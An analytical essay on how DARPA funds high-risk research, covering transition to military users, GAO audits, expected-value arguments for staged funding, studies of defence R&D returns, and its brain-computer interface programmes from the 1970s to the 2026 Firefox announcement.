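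Programmes normally end when their time runs out, and the manager may have left by then. Elliott arrived in 2017, started the pilot in 2018, issued the call for ASKEM in 2021 and left in 2023. A 42-month programme would have run well past his departure even if work had begun before DARPA announced the teams in September 2022. This is a common risk when managers serve fixed terms. A typical DARPA programme lasts about four years, so a manager who spends the first two years on pilots will probably leave somebody else to finish the work and find a user for it.

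### Who can take over a result

DARPA calls finding a user for a technology "transition" and describes several routes. A military service may turn the technology into a "program of record", an established programme with its own place in the budget. A company may sell it to civilians first, in the hope that a larger market will improve it and lower the price before the military buys it. A result can also feed into more research, as when the modelling pilot grew into ASKEM.

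Elliott helped launch dozens of start-ups from his programmes. The type of agreement can also help, because a team that completes a prototype under an other transaction may then receive a production contract.

Transition, the move from DARPA research to military use, is easiest when there is an obvious customer. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) gives the example of RadioMap, a DARPA programme to help the military make better use of the radio spectrum. The Marine Corps, a likely user, was already helping to test it, and DARPA hoped to have it working in 2017.

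Many results find no buyer because of a funding gap that officials call the "valley of death". Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) explains that buyers may want more mature technology than research organisations are willing to fund. For example, a DARPA team might show that a robot can climb a staircase. An Army buyer would want to know whether it can climb hundreds of staircases in the rain, who will repair it and how long soldiers need to learn to use it. Answering those questions costs money, and each side can reasonably see that work as the other's job. The gap lies roughly where the science and technology budget ends (6.3) and funding for prototypes for realistic testing begins (6.4).

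Transition also takes different skills. Elliott said that it requires somebody willing to knock on "a thousand doors" in the Pentagon, whereas DARPA traditionally hired people for their ambition, ideas and ability to communicate. Private investors can fill part of the gap, especially for software, which a company can expand quickly. They have helped less with technologies such as mineral processing, where a new company needs a lot of capital and has to compete with very large firms.

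### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's results reach users, a step known as transition. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reports that DARPA successfully completed 150 programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO found some successful transitions among them but could not give a reliable rate, because DARPA had not defined or assessed transition consistently. Even a reliable rate would probably have been higher than the rate for all the programmes DARPA starts, because it would have excluded those that DARPA did not complete successfully.

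GAO then examined a random sample of ten programmes. The factors that mattered most for transition were demand from the military or industry, and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually visible when a programme started. Ten cases are too few to show how much either factor helps, but the finding suggests that it is worth asking about customers early.

However, insisting too strictly on an obvious buyer would push DARPA towards safe projects. Licklider's office funded Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse and video calling in 1968. Elliott said that much of the computing world thought Engelbart was a lunatic, and some of his ideas took decades to become mainstream. DARPA might have turned him down if it had required an obvious buyer.

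GAO found that DARPA treated technology transition as a secondary priority, left it to programme managers, gave them little training in it and did not regularly examine their transition plans at reviews. GAO recommended that DARPA assess these plans at its existing milestone reviews, train managers more and share more technical data from finished programmes.

The Defense Department declined to order DARPA to carry out any of GAO's three recommendations. It replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme's life, and that tailored training suited managers who stay for only a short time. It also refused to make DARPA use the government's data repositories. DARPA moved its transition support staff into the director's office, but in June 2018 it confirmed it planned no further action. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

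GAO found in an earlier audit that other Pentagon programmes, set up specifically to support transition, claimed a higher average success rate of over 70 per cent. Comparing DARPA with them is unfair because it starts with much less mature ideas. Their rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because about a quarter of the projects went to bodies such as test centres for further development.

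More broadly, the department defended DARPA by arguing that the agency exists to advance what is possible, while others are responsible for refining and delivering equipment. A result can therefore be useful even if no military service adopts it. In an older study of DARPA's transition rate, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies similarly noted that transition is only one of the agency's responsibilities and that its work has also produced commercial spin-offs.

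This is a fair answer to anyone who judges DARPA only by the equipment soldiers carry, but it does not address GAO's complaint about record-keeping. DARPA could count separately the results that a service adopted, those that a company sold, those that led to further research and those that led to nothing. Without consistent records of that kind, supporters can cite the computer mouse and critics can cite projects that stalled between research and military use, but neither can show how typical their examples are.

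## Why pay for projects that will probably fail?

DARPA will approve a programme with a one-in-ten chance of success. This can be a sensible use of money if the successes are worth enough to cover the cost of the failures.

The usual way to weigh such a bet is its expected value, the average result if somebody made the same bet many times. Write p for the chance of success, V for the value of a success and C for the cost:

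expected value = pV − C

Suppose a hypothetical project costs $100 million, has a 5 per cent chance of working and would be worth $1,500 million if it did. If the agency pays the whole cost at the start, the expected value is 0.05 × $1,500 million − $100 million, an average loss of $25 million, even though success would be worth 15 times the cost.

### Paying in stages

The same project could instead be split into three stages costing $5 million, $20 million and $75 million. If it has a 20 per cent chance of passing the first stage and a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the others, its overall chance of success is still 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The agency pays for each later stage only if the project has passed the previous one.

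| Stage | Cost ($ million) | Chance of reaching it | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap first test | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Working model | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Full prototype | 75 | 10% | 7.5 |
| Whole project | 100 | | 16.5 |

The expected value is now $75 million minus $16.5 million, a gain of $58.5 million. The improvement comes entirely from money the agency doesn't spend, because four times out of five it stops after spending $5 million. The technology is no more likely to work than before. The prize needed to break even falls from $2,000 million to $330 million.

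The order of the tests also matters. If the project had a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the first two stages and a 20 per cent chance of passing the last, its expected cost would double to $33.75 million, because more projects that eventually fail would reach the expensive stage. An agency should therefore run the test a project is most likely to fail early, if it can do so cheaply.

DARPA's RealNose programme shows why this is harder in practice. It began in 2007 as an attempt to build an artificial dog's nose that could detect chemical weapons, using real smell-receptor proteins. DARPA stopped it three years later, after the proteins proved too unstable at room temperature, according to Scientific American's *Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons* (2015). Stopping was the right decision. A small project might have found the problem sooner, though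 it may look more obvious now than it did in 2007.

### Twenty bets at once

Even when funded in stages, the hypothetical project fails 19 times out of 20. If an agency backs 20 such projects and their outcomes are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them fail (0.95 to the power of 20) and a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Raising the chance of at least one success to 90 per cent would take 45 projects.

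Funding more projects makes the overall result depend less on luck, but it doesn't improve the average return per project. Twenty projects that each lose $25 million on average will together lose $500 million on average. The Pentagon can, however, survive a run of failures that would bankrupt a small company.

The 64 per cent figure also assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 projects need electrodes that keep working in the brain for many years, and that there is a 25 per cent chance that anyone can make them. If the electrodes work, each project has a 20 per cent chance of success. If they don't, every project fails. Each project still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls from 64 to 25 per cent.

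Outside developments can also force a programme to change course, as large language models did with a couple of Joshua Elliott's programmes. Funding rival teams protects less than it seems to if they all share the same assumption.

### Gates that leak, and values nobody knows

The gain from staging depends on the agency stopping failing projects. Suppose that at each gate the agency continues half of the projects it should stop, and none of these ever succeeds. The expected cost rises from $16.5 million to $43.25 million, and the expected value falls to $31.75 million. If the agency never stops any project, its expected loss is again $25 million.

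Strict gates can also reduce expected value. If the first test wrongly rejects half of the projects that deserve to pass, the expected cost falls to $10.75 million, but the chance of success also halves, and the expected value drops to $26.75 million. In this example, rejecting half the good projects is slightly worse than keeping half the bad ones. This gives managers a reason to be lenient at the first gate, when continuing costs little, and stricter before the expensive stage.

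Scientific American reported that when a DARPA project starts to look unfeasible, programme managers often change the criteria for success and salvage what they can instead of cancelling the contract. This was good judgement when Elliott replaced obsolete software with a language model, but it can also keep a failing project going under a new description, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

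The value of success, V, is even harder to estimate. A company can estimate how many people will buy its product, but an extra minute's warning of a nerve gas attack has no market price, and its value depends on whether an attack ever happens. V also depends on when the project succeeds. If the $1,500 million arrives 20 years late, and money invested elsewhere would earn 5 per cent a year, it is worth only about $565 million today. The invented project's expected value falls from $58.5 million to about $12 million.

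No one knows p, the chance of success, either, and a track record is little help in estimating it when success is rare. Twenty failures in a row would happen 36 per cent of the time if each project had a 5 per cent chance, and 82 per cent of the time if each had a 1 per cent chance. An agency that had seen 20 failures could easily be in either position. Yet at 1 per cent, the project loses money for the same expected cost of $16.5 million.

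Programme managers have to sell their ideas to DARPA's leaders, so their estimates of a project's chance of success are probably too high. A record of past forecasts and results would help correct them. In 2015, however, a DARPA spokesperson told Scientific American that the agency could not determine how often its projects met their goals or how often it cancelled contracts.

### When success does harm

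A private investor who backs a failed company loses only the money invested, but military research can leave people worse off even when it succeeds. Curtis Bell, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, worried that brain stimulation developed to treat patients could one day be used to subdue people, as surgeons once used lobotomies on troublesome prisoners.

The formula therefore needs a term for harm. Write H for the harm that a success would do, in the same units as V:

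expected value = p(V − H) − C

The answer turns negative when H is greater than V − C/p. For the staged project, that threshold is $1,500 million − $330 million, so the project is not worthwhile if the harm exceeds $1,170 million. If a success has only a one-in-ten chance of causing the harm, the threshold rises to $11,700 million.

A better prosthetic arm is very unlikely to do that much damage, but a weapon might if rivals copy it or if it makes a war more likely. Some harms come from the attempt, such as an injury to a volunteer in a failed trial. Those belong with the cost, because they can happen whether or not the project works.

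The case for funding many small, risky projects is weaker when their success could do harm. Stage gates limit what the agency spends on technology that doesn't work, but a dangerous technology that works will pass every technical test. Funding more dangerous projects raises the chance of harm. If each of the 20 projects would do serious harm by succeeding, the 64 per cent chance of at least one success is also a 64 per cent chance of serious harm.

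A gate can limit harm if reviewers also ask what a project's success would lead to, and can stop it even when it is going well. Geoffrey Ling, the neurologist and Army colonel who ran DARPA's Biological Technologies Office in 2015, said that each of its programmes had a bioethics advisory board. James Giordano, an ethicist who advised one of the programmes, thought this was far more scrutiny than most civilian research receives. But George Dyson, a historian of science, pointed out that nothing guaranteed the Pentagon would listen to the advisers.

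### Avoiding surprise

The military has a further argument, which goes back to DARPA's founding. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US government created DARPA the following year to prevent similar surprises by developing new technologies first. On this argument, V includes both what American forces would gain from using a technology and the losses they would avoid by getting it before an enemy. Ling applied this to biology, where he argued that if these technologies were inevitable, DARPA had a duty to invent them first.

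The argument gives even failed projects some value. RealNose's failure gave the Pentagon a reason to doubt that anyone else would soon build a sensor from the same proteins. The evidence was weak, since a rival might stabilise the proteins or build a sensor without them. But such evidence can still be useful, and the early stages of a project provide much of it for a small part of the full cost.

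But fear of surprise can justify almost any project. Ling, for example, suggested that an expert on planets around other stars could help DARPA prepare for threats from outer space. Nobody can prove that a rival isn't working on something in secret, and a project's advocates can imagine as large a loss as they like. If a surprise would cost the country $1 trillion, a project with an expected cost of $16.5 million needs only a one-in-60,000 chance of preventing it. At one in a million, the project is a waste of money, and no one can tell the two probabilities apart.

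The Pentagon has a limited budget, so it needs a way to rank threats. Supporters of a project should be able to say who might build the technology, roughly when, and what the United States would lose if they did. They should also explain why inventing it first would help more than alternatives such as watching foreign laboratories or working on a defence. For example, being first to engineer a dangerous microbe wouldn't by itself protect anyone from it.

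Ling's claim that the technology is inevitable affects both V and H. If somebody else would invent it three years later, DARPA's money buys a three-year lead. V should be the value of that lead, which may be a small fraction of what the technology is worth. H should also be smaller, unless DARPA's work prompted the rival to try.

### "Look, the Internet!"

DARPA's supporters usually defend its record by citing the internet and GPS, the satellite navigation system. The agency contributed to both achievements, but using them as evidence for its method is an example of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that survived. The list leaves out projects that very few people have heard of, such as RealNose.

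Two agencies could have equally impressive lists of successes even if one came out ahead overall and the other lost money. Say each had ten famous successes worth $1,500 million apiece, and their projects cost an average of $16.5 million. If the first agency ran 200 projects, it would have spent $3,300 million and come out $11,700 million ahead. If the second ran 1,000, it would have spent $16,500 million and lost $1,500 million.

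Pierre Azoulay, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained to Scientific American that "pointing to great successes is not enough" and summed up DARPA's idea of evaluation as "Look, the Internet!" DARPA did not analyse internally whether its managers were choosing the best teams. The article found little evidence that they chose winners more reliably than peer review does.

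Alicia Jackson, Ling's deputy, laughed at the suggestion that her office should be more introspective. She said that its budget was 1 per cent of the National Institutes of Health's, which left little for overheads, and that DARPA had a really good track record, then began to list its successes, starting with the internet. Her point about overheads has some merit for a small office, but recording whether each project met its original goal would cost very little compared with the research.

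DARPA's defenders argue more convincingly that in this kind of research one enormous success can pay for everything else, so a low success rate doesn't show that the money was wasted. If DARPA had spent $5.04 billion, the amount it requested for 2027, every year since 1958, the total would be about $350 billion. Many people would value the internet at far more than that.

However, DARPA deserves only part of the credit for that value. Other funders and companies built most of today's internet, and somebody would probably have connected computers into large networks eventually without the ARPANET. A success from 1969 is also weak evidence of how a programme that DARPA chooses in 2026 will turn out, because the managers are different and private companies now spend heavily in the field.

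Elliott's point that few programmes fail completely is another reply, but nobody can check it without better records.

Governments have copied the DARPA model for energy, intelligence and health, and its admirers sometimes treat this as proof that it works, but that list omits a failed copy. The Department of Homeland Security's version, HSARPA, existed briefly and then collapsed, Elliott told Statecraft. People who were involved blamed the lack of a clear mission.

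### Comparing winners with near-losers

A fairer test compares funded projects with similar ones that were turned down. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Air Force research awards to small businesses. Traditionally the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

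Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded those above a cutoff set by the available money. Firms just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

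| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the small-business programme | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
| Patent | About 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |

Specified awards did make firms more likely to win further small-business awards. That is a poor result for the Air Force, which can use the technology only if the firm later wins another kind of contract.

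Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer past defence contracts, but Howell and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the difference. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to the specified competitions, and specified awards led to more patenting when their topics were worded less narrowly.

The first open awards were worth only about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for the specified ones, so the study is good evidence that a very small first award can produce useful results. It is weaker evidence about projects that will probably fail, because many of the firms were adapting products they were already developing for private customers, and about one firm in six in the whole sample won a later defence contract. That contract might also be for a different technology from the one the award funded. DARPA falls between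 the two kinds of competition, since its managers choose the problem and set the targets but leave the method to the teams.

Two of the researchers had ties to the department. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the research. However, the study's design leaves them little room to bias the result.

A newer study, *Defence innovation and procurement reform* (Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff, 2026), evaluates the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology. The study matched companies whose products appeared in the unit's catalogue between 2017 and 2025 with other defence contractors of similar size, age, location and line of business, then compared how each group's contracts changed over time. Before listing, the two groups were equally likely to win a defence contract. Afterwards, the listed companies won more and larger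 contracts.

Kapstein and colleagues describe this as strong causal evidence, but a product enters the catalogue only after a successful prototype. Since 2016 only about 6 per cent of proposals have won money for a prototype, and the companies whose prototypes failed never reached the catalogue. Some companies may have won later contracts because their product worked, which matching companies by size and age cannot account for. The study shows that companies do well after a successful prototype, but it cannot show whether the funded projects as a whole, including the failures, were worth their cost.

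Both studies cite Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons founded in 2017, as a success. Howell and colleagues trace its first government contract to an open Air Force award in 2019, while Kapstein and colleagues describe its growth after it entered the catalogue in 2021. Each programme may have helped, but crediting both with the whole company's success would count it twice. Anduril also had private investors, whose backing might have been enough without either programme.

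The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) is more cautious about the small-business awards. It compares award winners with similar firms that received other federal money, and warns that such comparisons cannot definitively show what the awards caused.

### Does defence research pay for the wider economy?

Supporters also argue that military research encourages private companies to do more research. It could also have the opposite effect, because government projects might hire away scientists whom companies need. Simply comparing industries that receive more military funding with those that receive less can't settle the question, since governments may favour industries that are already growing.

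*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that defence research increased private research and productivity growth. The paper used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. To address the problem of favoured industries, it relied on predicted changes in defence research spending, which have less to do with how well a particular industry is doing.

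Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found less encouraging results for the United States. They selected the largely unexpected major changes in research funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War and tracked the economy for up to 15 years after each. In a version revised in December 2025, they estimated that nondefence research returned between 140 and 210 per cent. For defence research, they found little evidence of a lasting rise in productivity, and their estimates varied too much to support a figure for the return. Private research spending rose after an increase in defence research, but the gain later reversed.

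The two results conflict less than they first appear to. Both studies found that private research rises at first. Moretti and colleagues compared many industries and countries, while Fieldhouse and Mertens studied a single national economy, in which a modest effect is easy to miss. Fieldhouse and Mertens also suggest that defence research might spread less widely because much of it is secret and because new defence money goes mostly to developing and improving products, whereas nondefence money does more to support basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

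Military research may still raise productivity even though the estimate is inconclusive, and raising productivity isn't the Pentagon's main reason for funding it. But anyone who justifies speculative military research by its civilian benefits has to explain why the same money wouldn't do more at a civilian agency, where the evidence of a return is much stronger.

Neither study isolates DARPA, which accounted for about 2 per cent of the Pentagon's research budget in 2026. The studies of the Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit do not compare DARPA's teams with those it turned down. Howell and colleagues could compare the Air Force's winners and losers because it had kept the losers' scores, although it had accidentally destroyed those from several earlier years. DARPA's managers choose teams at their own discretion, so researchers have no clear cutoff to study. The agency could still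 keep track of the teams it rejects, or draw lots when a manager rates two proposals equally and can afford only one.

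## What has the funding of brain interfaces produced?

DARPA first paid for research on brain-computer interfaces in 1974 and announced its newest programme, Firefox, in August 2026. The research it funded has helped paralysed people move robotic arms and feel through them, and in one study it improved the memory of people with epilepsy. Hardly any of this work has become equipment that soldiers or veterans use. A persistent problem is that the best signals come from inside the skull, and few healthy people would accept brain surgery to provide them.

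### From a silent typewriter to a robotic arm

In 1973 Jacques Vidal, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a speculative paper on direct communication between brains and computers. He coined the term "brain-computer interface" and suggested that electrical signals from the brain might one day control artificial limbs or spaceships. DARPA started its biocybernetics programme the following year, with teams at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Niko McCarty and Milan Cvitkovic describe the programme in Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology*, their 2023 history and database of the agency's brain research. One of its products was a "silent, fast typewriter" that took its signals from electrodes attached to the user's muscles, not from the brain.

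DARPA's interest then faded for about two decades. It returned in 1999 with a programme that brought together biologists, computer scientists and engineers of very small devices, and paid for three well-known experiments on monkeys. Miguel Nicolelis built a device that helped monkeys reach for and grasp objects. Richard Andersen decoded brain signals from three monkeys and used them to position a cursor while the animals kept still. John Donoghue showed that a few neurons in the motor cortex, which controls movement, were enough to move a cursor.

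A handful of neurons can be enough to estimate an intended movement, because a neuron in the motor cortex tends to fire faster when a monkey intends to move in one direction than in another. A program first records several neurons while the monkey moves its arm, and identifies the direction in which each one fires fastest. Later it estimates the intended movement from the firing rates alone.

DARPA expanded this work in 2001 and then turned to artificial limbs. From about 2004 it spent at least $150 million on Human Assisted Neuro Devices, which aimed to give amputees prosthetics they could control by thought. This was probably the agency's most expensive brain programme, according to Codon. Another programme, Revolutionizing Prosthetics, let patients control and feel an artificial arm and hand, and fly an aircraft in a simulator. Nathan's robotic arm belongs to the same line of work.

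These achievements depended on electrodes that surgeons had implanted in the brain. Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues (2021), in *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development*, call such implants "fundamentally incompatible" with use by able-bodied soldiers. The researchers had a reason to stress the drawbacks, because their employer, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), was developing an alternative. But few people would dispute that the need for surgery makes implants unsuitable for healthy soldiers.

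### Why a good signal needs surgery

When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to the neuron can distinguish that pulse from the activity of neighbouring neurons. A surgeon has to open the skull to place an electrode that close, and DARPA warns that the body's immune response may degrade the sensor over time. An implant also covers only a small part of the brain.

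Sensors outside the head avoid these risks, but lose either detail or speed. Electroencephalography (EEG), which Hans Berger demonstrated in 1929, records electrical activity through the scalp. It is quick and portable, but the skull weakens and spreads the signal, and each sensor picks up the combined activity of a great many neurons.

Other methods detect neural activity through changes in blood oxygen, because the body sends more oxygen-rich blood to active neurons. Blood changes colour slightly as it gains or loses oxygen, so a cap that shines near-infrared light through the head can detect the change. According to Scholl and colleagues, this method could distinguish volumes of about one cubic centimetre, and the blood response peaked three to five seconds after the neurons became active. A person could therefore use it to answer a yes-or-no question but not to steer a drone around a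 tree.

| Method | What it detects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical pulses from individual neurons | Brain surgery, and a small area covered |
| EEG | Combined electrical activity at the scalp | Blurred, noisy signal |
| Magnetoencephalography | Magnetic fields from active neurons | Large, expensive equipment that nearby magnetic fields disturb |
| Near-infrared light, or a magnetic resonance scanner | Changes in blood oxygen | Delay of several seconds |
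| Coherent light | Tiny movements of tissue as neurons fire | Very faint signal, hidden under scalp and skull |

Some methods fall between implanted electrodes and devices that need no surgery. Ultrasound can follow blood flow over a much wider area than implanted electrodes cover, according to Caltech's *window into the brain*. Caltech researchers imaged an adult's brain through a piece of artificial skull that lets sound pass. This is safer than putting electrodes in the brain, but a soldier would still need surgery to open the skull.

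### A memory aid for people with epilepsy

Surgery is easier to justify for somebody with a serious injury or illness. More than 270,000 service members had been diagnosed with traumatic brain injury since 2000, according to DARPA's *RAM*, and such injuries often damage memory. In November 2013 the agency launched Restoring Active Memory (RAM) to develop a fully implantable wireless device.

RAM built on an earlier DARPA programme that had given about $15 million to the University of Southern California and Wake Forest University. Ted Berger, who led the work at Southern California, spent six years testing a memory device on rats and primates and then ran out of money for human trials. Elon Musk gave him $1 million, partly to pay for them, so the results that followed were not due to DARPA's funding alone.

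The best-known result came in 2018, when the two universities tested the idea on people whom doctors were already treating for epilepsy. The volunteers had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is central to forming memories. DARPA's *Progress in Quest to Develop a Human Memory Prosthesis* (2018) explains the procedure:

1. A volunteer saw a simple image, such as a block of colour. The screen went blank for a short time, and the volunteer then had to pick out the image from several others.
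2. The researchers recorded how neurons fired in two connected parts of the hippocampus. One, CA3, is active when information comes in, and the other, CA1, is active as the hippocampus sends information out.
3. From the trials that volunteers got right, the researchers built a mathematical model that predicted the CA1 pattern from the CA3 pattern.
4. In later trials, the model read CA3 as it fired and calculated what CA1 should do. The electrodes then delivered that pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses.

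The pulses corresponded to the kind of firing that goes with remembering something correctly. They did not contain a picture of the colour block, and they added to the brain's normal activity without replacing it.

Memory performance improved by an average of 37 per cent over the baseline. For a volunteer who chose correctly 50 times in 100 without help, a gain of that size would mean about 68 correct choices. In a second test, volunteers tried to recognise distinctive photographs up to 75 minutes later, and their performance improved by an average of 35 per cent.

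This result was impressive, but the single figure makes it look more certain than it was. In the same announcement, DARPA described the gain as "up to 37 percent", which would make 37 percent the best result rather than the typical one. The agency did not give the number of patients, though Dong Song, one of the researchers, told Codon that over 40 people with epilepsy eventually tested the prosthesis. DARPA compared trials with stimulation to trials without it. A more rigorous comparison would use the same amount of current in a random pattern, to show whether the calculated code mattered or whether any stimulation would have helped.

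Someone who gets better at choosing a picture from a short list may still forget a conversation or whether they took their medication. The volunteers also had epilepsy, whereas RAM's intended users had brain injuries, which may disrupt memory differently.

A second RAM team, at the University of Pennsylvania, used a system that stimulated the brain only when it predicted that the person was about to fail to remember something. Volunteers' recall of word lists improved by 15 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 37 per cent, because the tasks were different.

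The prosthesis from the University of Southern California and Wake Forest never became a product. The researchers had used an existing recording machine from Blackrock Neurotech, with electrodes that were removed after two weeks, and their advance was mainly in the algorithms. Kernel, a neurotechnology company, licensed some of the work but dropped it after about a year. Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania founded Nia Therapeutics to develop the group's version of brain stimulation for memory loss.

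### A million neurons

While RAM worked with a small area of the hippocampus, Neural Engineering System Design (NESD) aimed to communicate with more than a million neurons at once. In 2017 DARPA awarded $65 million under NESD to Brown, Columbia, the University of California, Berkeley, two research institutes and a company called Paradromics, as Mukherjee (2017) reported in *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Fund Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Some teams worked on implants to restore speech. One team planned a holographic microscope that could follow a million neurons.

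A million neurons is only about one in 86,000 of those in a human brain. The number mattered because sight and hearing involve far more information than moving a cursor. A blind person might manage with a few blurred spots of light, but would need much richer signals to recognise a face. NESD therefore worked towards implants that could carry more detail, and left the problem of surgery to a different programme.

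### N3 and six ways to avoid the scalpel

In March 2018 DARPA announced Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), a programme to develop a device that healthy service members could put on before a mission and take off afterwards. The device had to read from and write to the brain through at least 16 channels, each covering one cubic millimetre of tissue. The round trip of reading and writing had to take no more than 50 milliseconds.

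These targets were far beyond what blood-flow methods could do. Those methods resolve a cubic centimetre, which is 1,000 times the volume DARPA wanted, and their delay of three to five seconds is 60 to 100 times as long as its target. The targets were still modest compared with those for implants, since a cubic millimetre contains thousands of neurons.

DARPA chose six teams, whose methods appear in DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019):

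| Team leader | Reading from the brain | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles near neurons turn electrical signals into magnetic ones, which a device outside the head detects | The same particles turn magnetic signals into electrical ones |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Ultrasound guides light into and out of the brain | Electric fields overlap at the chosen spot |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Coherent light detects changes as neurons fire | None listed |
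| Palo Alto Research Center | None listed | Ultrasound and magnetic fields together create a small current |
| Rice University | Scattered light reveals neural activity | Genetic changes make neurons respond to magnetic fields |
| Teledyne | Small sensors detect the brain's magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound stimulates neurons |

The Battelle and Rice designs were the least like a headset. Battelle planned to deliver its particles to neurons without surgery, and Rice planned to use a virus to carry instructions for new proteins into brain cells. DARPA called these methods "minutely invasive". A user could remove the outer device after a mission but could not undo a genetic change in the same way.

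Because the methods relied on different physics, a single problem was unlikely to stop all six teams. If the skull scattered ultrasound too much, the teams using magnetic sensors or light alone could continue.

The programme also required teams to pass each stage before starting the next. Teams had a year to show that they could read from and write to the brain through the skull, then 18 months to build working devices and test them on animals. Those still in the programme would spend the last 18 months testing on people. Two teams reported grants of $19.48 million and $18 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. Codon puts N3's total budget at $125 million or more.

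DARPA now lists N3 as complete, and the programme's last public status report said that a team had begun testing on people in the final phase, according to Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED*. The listing means only that the programme has ended, not that it met its targets. McCarty and Cvitkovic complain that DARPA doesn't readily disclose the results of its grants, which makes it hard to rank the six teams. APL's progress is easier to trace, because DARPA chose the same kind of optical method for Firefox.

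### Watching neurons move

APL's idea was to detect the movement of brain tissue when neurons fire, instead of their electrical signals. The tissue shifts by tens of nanometres, less than a thousandth of the width of a human hair. It moves almost immediately, so a sensor that could detect the movement would avoid the long wait for blood flow to change.

Coherent light makes this possible because its waves keep a steady rhythm. A detector can measure the brightness of the returning light and also its phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. The method works as follows:

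1. The instrument splits a laser beam in two. One beam goes into the tissue and the other, the reference beam, stays outside.
2. Tissue scatters the light. Most of the light that comes back has bounced so many times that it can't form an image, but a small part has scattered very little.
3. The returning light meets the reference beam on a camera. The waves strengthen each other where they are in step and cancel where they are not, and the resulting pattern is a hologram.
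4. A computer converts the hologram into an image with a brightness and a phase at every point.
5. The computer compares the phase from one frame to the next. If the tissue has moved away by a distance d, the light has to travel an extra 2d, there and back.
6. From these changes it calculates how fast the tissue is moving. Researchers then have to separate the effect of firing neurons from heartbeat, breathing and blood flow.

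For light of wavelength λ, the change in phase in step 5 is:

phase change = 4πd/λ

If the tissue moves 30 nanometres and the light has a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres, as in Firefox, the phase changes by about 0.29 radians, or 16 degrees. This ignores the slightly shorter wavelength of light inside tissue. A good instrument can measure a change of that size, but it is much harder to find under a moving scalp, through bone, in the small fraction of light that has barely scattered.

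In 2021 Scholl and colleagues acknowledged that earlier studies of this fast optical signal had contradicted one another, and that nobody knew exactly which biological process caused it.

*Label-Free Functional Imaging of Vagus Nerve Stimulation-Evoked Potentials at the Cortical Surface* (RoaFiore, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of APL's holographic system on anaesthetised rats. The researchers cut a hole five millimetres wide in each rat's skull. They then stimulated the vagus nerve in the neck, which sends signals to the brain, and filmed the exposed surface of the brain at 4,000 frames a second.

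The tissue moved about five milliseconds after each pulse, and moved more when the current was stronger. To rule out ordinary twitching, the researchers paralysed eight of the rats and briefly stopped the ventilator during recordings. In some experiments, an electrode on the brain's surface recorded the response at the same time as the camera.

A delay of five milliseconds is well within N3's limit of 50. But to get a clear signal, the researchers averaged the response to 50 pulses, and also averaged over a spot 0.4 millimetres wide. A drone operator could not repeat a thought 50 times for each command. The rats also had open skulls, so the experiment did not test sensing through the skull, the hardest part of a wearable device. The work was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

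APL announced its main N3 result in November 2024. After several years of tests, its team concluded that tissue movement corresponded to neurons firing. In Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*, David Blodgett, who led the project, named two challenges. The first, which the published work addressed, was to find a suitable signal. The second was to record it through a person's scalp and skull.

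That is scientific progress, but it falls well short of N3's targets of 16 channels and a 50-millisecond round trip in a wearable device. It also falls well short of APL's 2019 plan to demonstrate control of a prosthetic limb, then a swarm of drones, and finally a cyber defence system.

### Firefox

DARPA now claims to have at least partly dealt with the second challenge. *Proposer Day* (2026), its announcement for interested researchers, describes a system that can record neural signals "at cortical depth in humans". The longer notice, *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026), attributes the recording to an optical fibre on the scalp, which picked up signals from a small population of neurons. If other researchers can confirm this, it will be the most important result from the work on coherent light.

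DARPA's announcements don't give enough detail to judge the claim. They leave out how many people took part, how clear the signal was, and whether the researchers had to average many repetitions, as they did with the rats.

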